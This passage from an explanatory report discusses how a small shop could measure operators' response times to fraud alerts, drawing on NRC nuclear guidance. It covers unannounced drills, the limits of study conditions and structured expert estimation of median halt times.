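Operators will probably perform better in even a careful study than they do at work. They know that someone is watching and that fraud is coming, whereas on a normal workday they may expect only false alarms. They also get practice during the study, and practice made drivers respond faster in the takeover studies. Each operator's response to their first bad batch is the best guide to unpractised performance, but the study has only 24 of these responses.

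The NRC's guide lists things a demonstration can't easily recreate, such as a locked door, a faulty radio or a worker on the far side of the plant when the fire starts. It calls for extra time to cover these and the variation between crews. The shop's equivalents might be an expired password, a frozen browser or an operator who has just gone to make coffee.

Drills run during normal work include these problems even if nobody anticipated them. Reid and colleagues recommend mixing invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the work people review. The right answer to an invented case is known by design. For a real past case, they suggest giving reviewers plenty of time to establish the answer, then comparing it with what operators catch under a normal load. They also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in finished work, which would show whether an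 operator who halted the right batch knew why.

In the shop, operators should know that drills happen but not when. The payment system blocks every staged batch whatever the operator does, and the team cancels the drill if real alerts are piling up. One drill per operator per shift would add less than 2 percent to the crew's alerts.

Drills have to look like real cases. If every staged batch uses the same invented street, operators will soon recognise it. They may also mistake a real fraud for a drill, so they must be required to halt both.

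At three drills a day, the shop would need 20 days to collect 59 results and about 100 days to collect 299. By then it might have a new monitor, refund policy or staff, and the earliest results would describe the old system. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat such tests, and whether a software update or a change of personnel should trigger one. Nuclear plants treat such testing as ongoing. In its guide, the NRC asks for periodic demonstrations, and an American industry standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants should calculate, validate and track the times. The shop could run drills continuously and start a new count after any change that might affect response times.

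### Asking experts when there are no data

A new system has no records, and some events are too rare or dangerous to stage. The designer then has to ask people who know the work, preferably through a fixed procedure. Coles and colleagues tried the NRC's procedure on a small scale. It starts with defining the question, choosing a panel with varied knowledge, and disclosing conflicts of interest. The experts then receive the same data and some training in probability and common biases. They form their own judgments, challenge each other's, and produce a result that shows the range of informed opinion.

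The trial was small, with six experts in a two-and-a-half-hour workshop and two more by email. They gave advice on how to estimate the time required and the time available, but were not asked to estimate the times themselves. The trial shows that a small organisation could carry out the procedure, but not that the experts' estimates would be accurate. One reason for caution is that the difficulty ratings failed to predict nuclear crews' response times.

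Experts may give better estimates if they adjust a measured time instead of inventing one. In 2004, a panel for the NRC's fire guide started from a base time for each step and added time for conditions that could slow people down. The shop could measure the median response during the day and ask experienced operators how much longer a response takes at four in the morning. Each operator should write down a low, middle and high figure before hearing anyone else's, because people tend to shift their estimates towards the first number they hear.

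When experts disagree about the median response time, the designer shouldn't average their estimates. If one expert puts the median at 45 seconds and another at 120, the formula predicts that 93 percent of halts will come in time under the first estimate and 67 percent under the second. The shop should plan its staffing for 120 seconds until it has run enough drills to find out which estimate is right.
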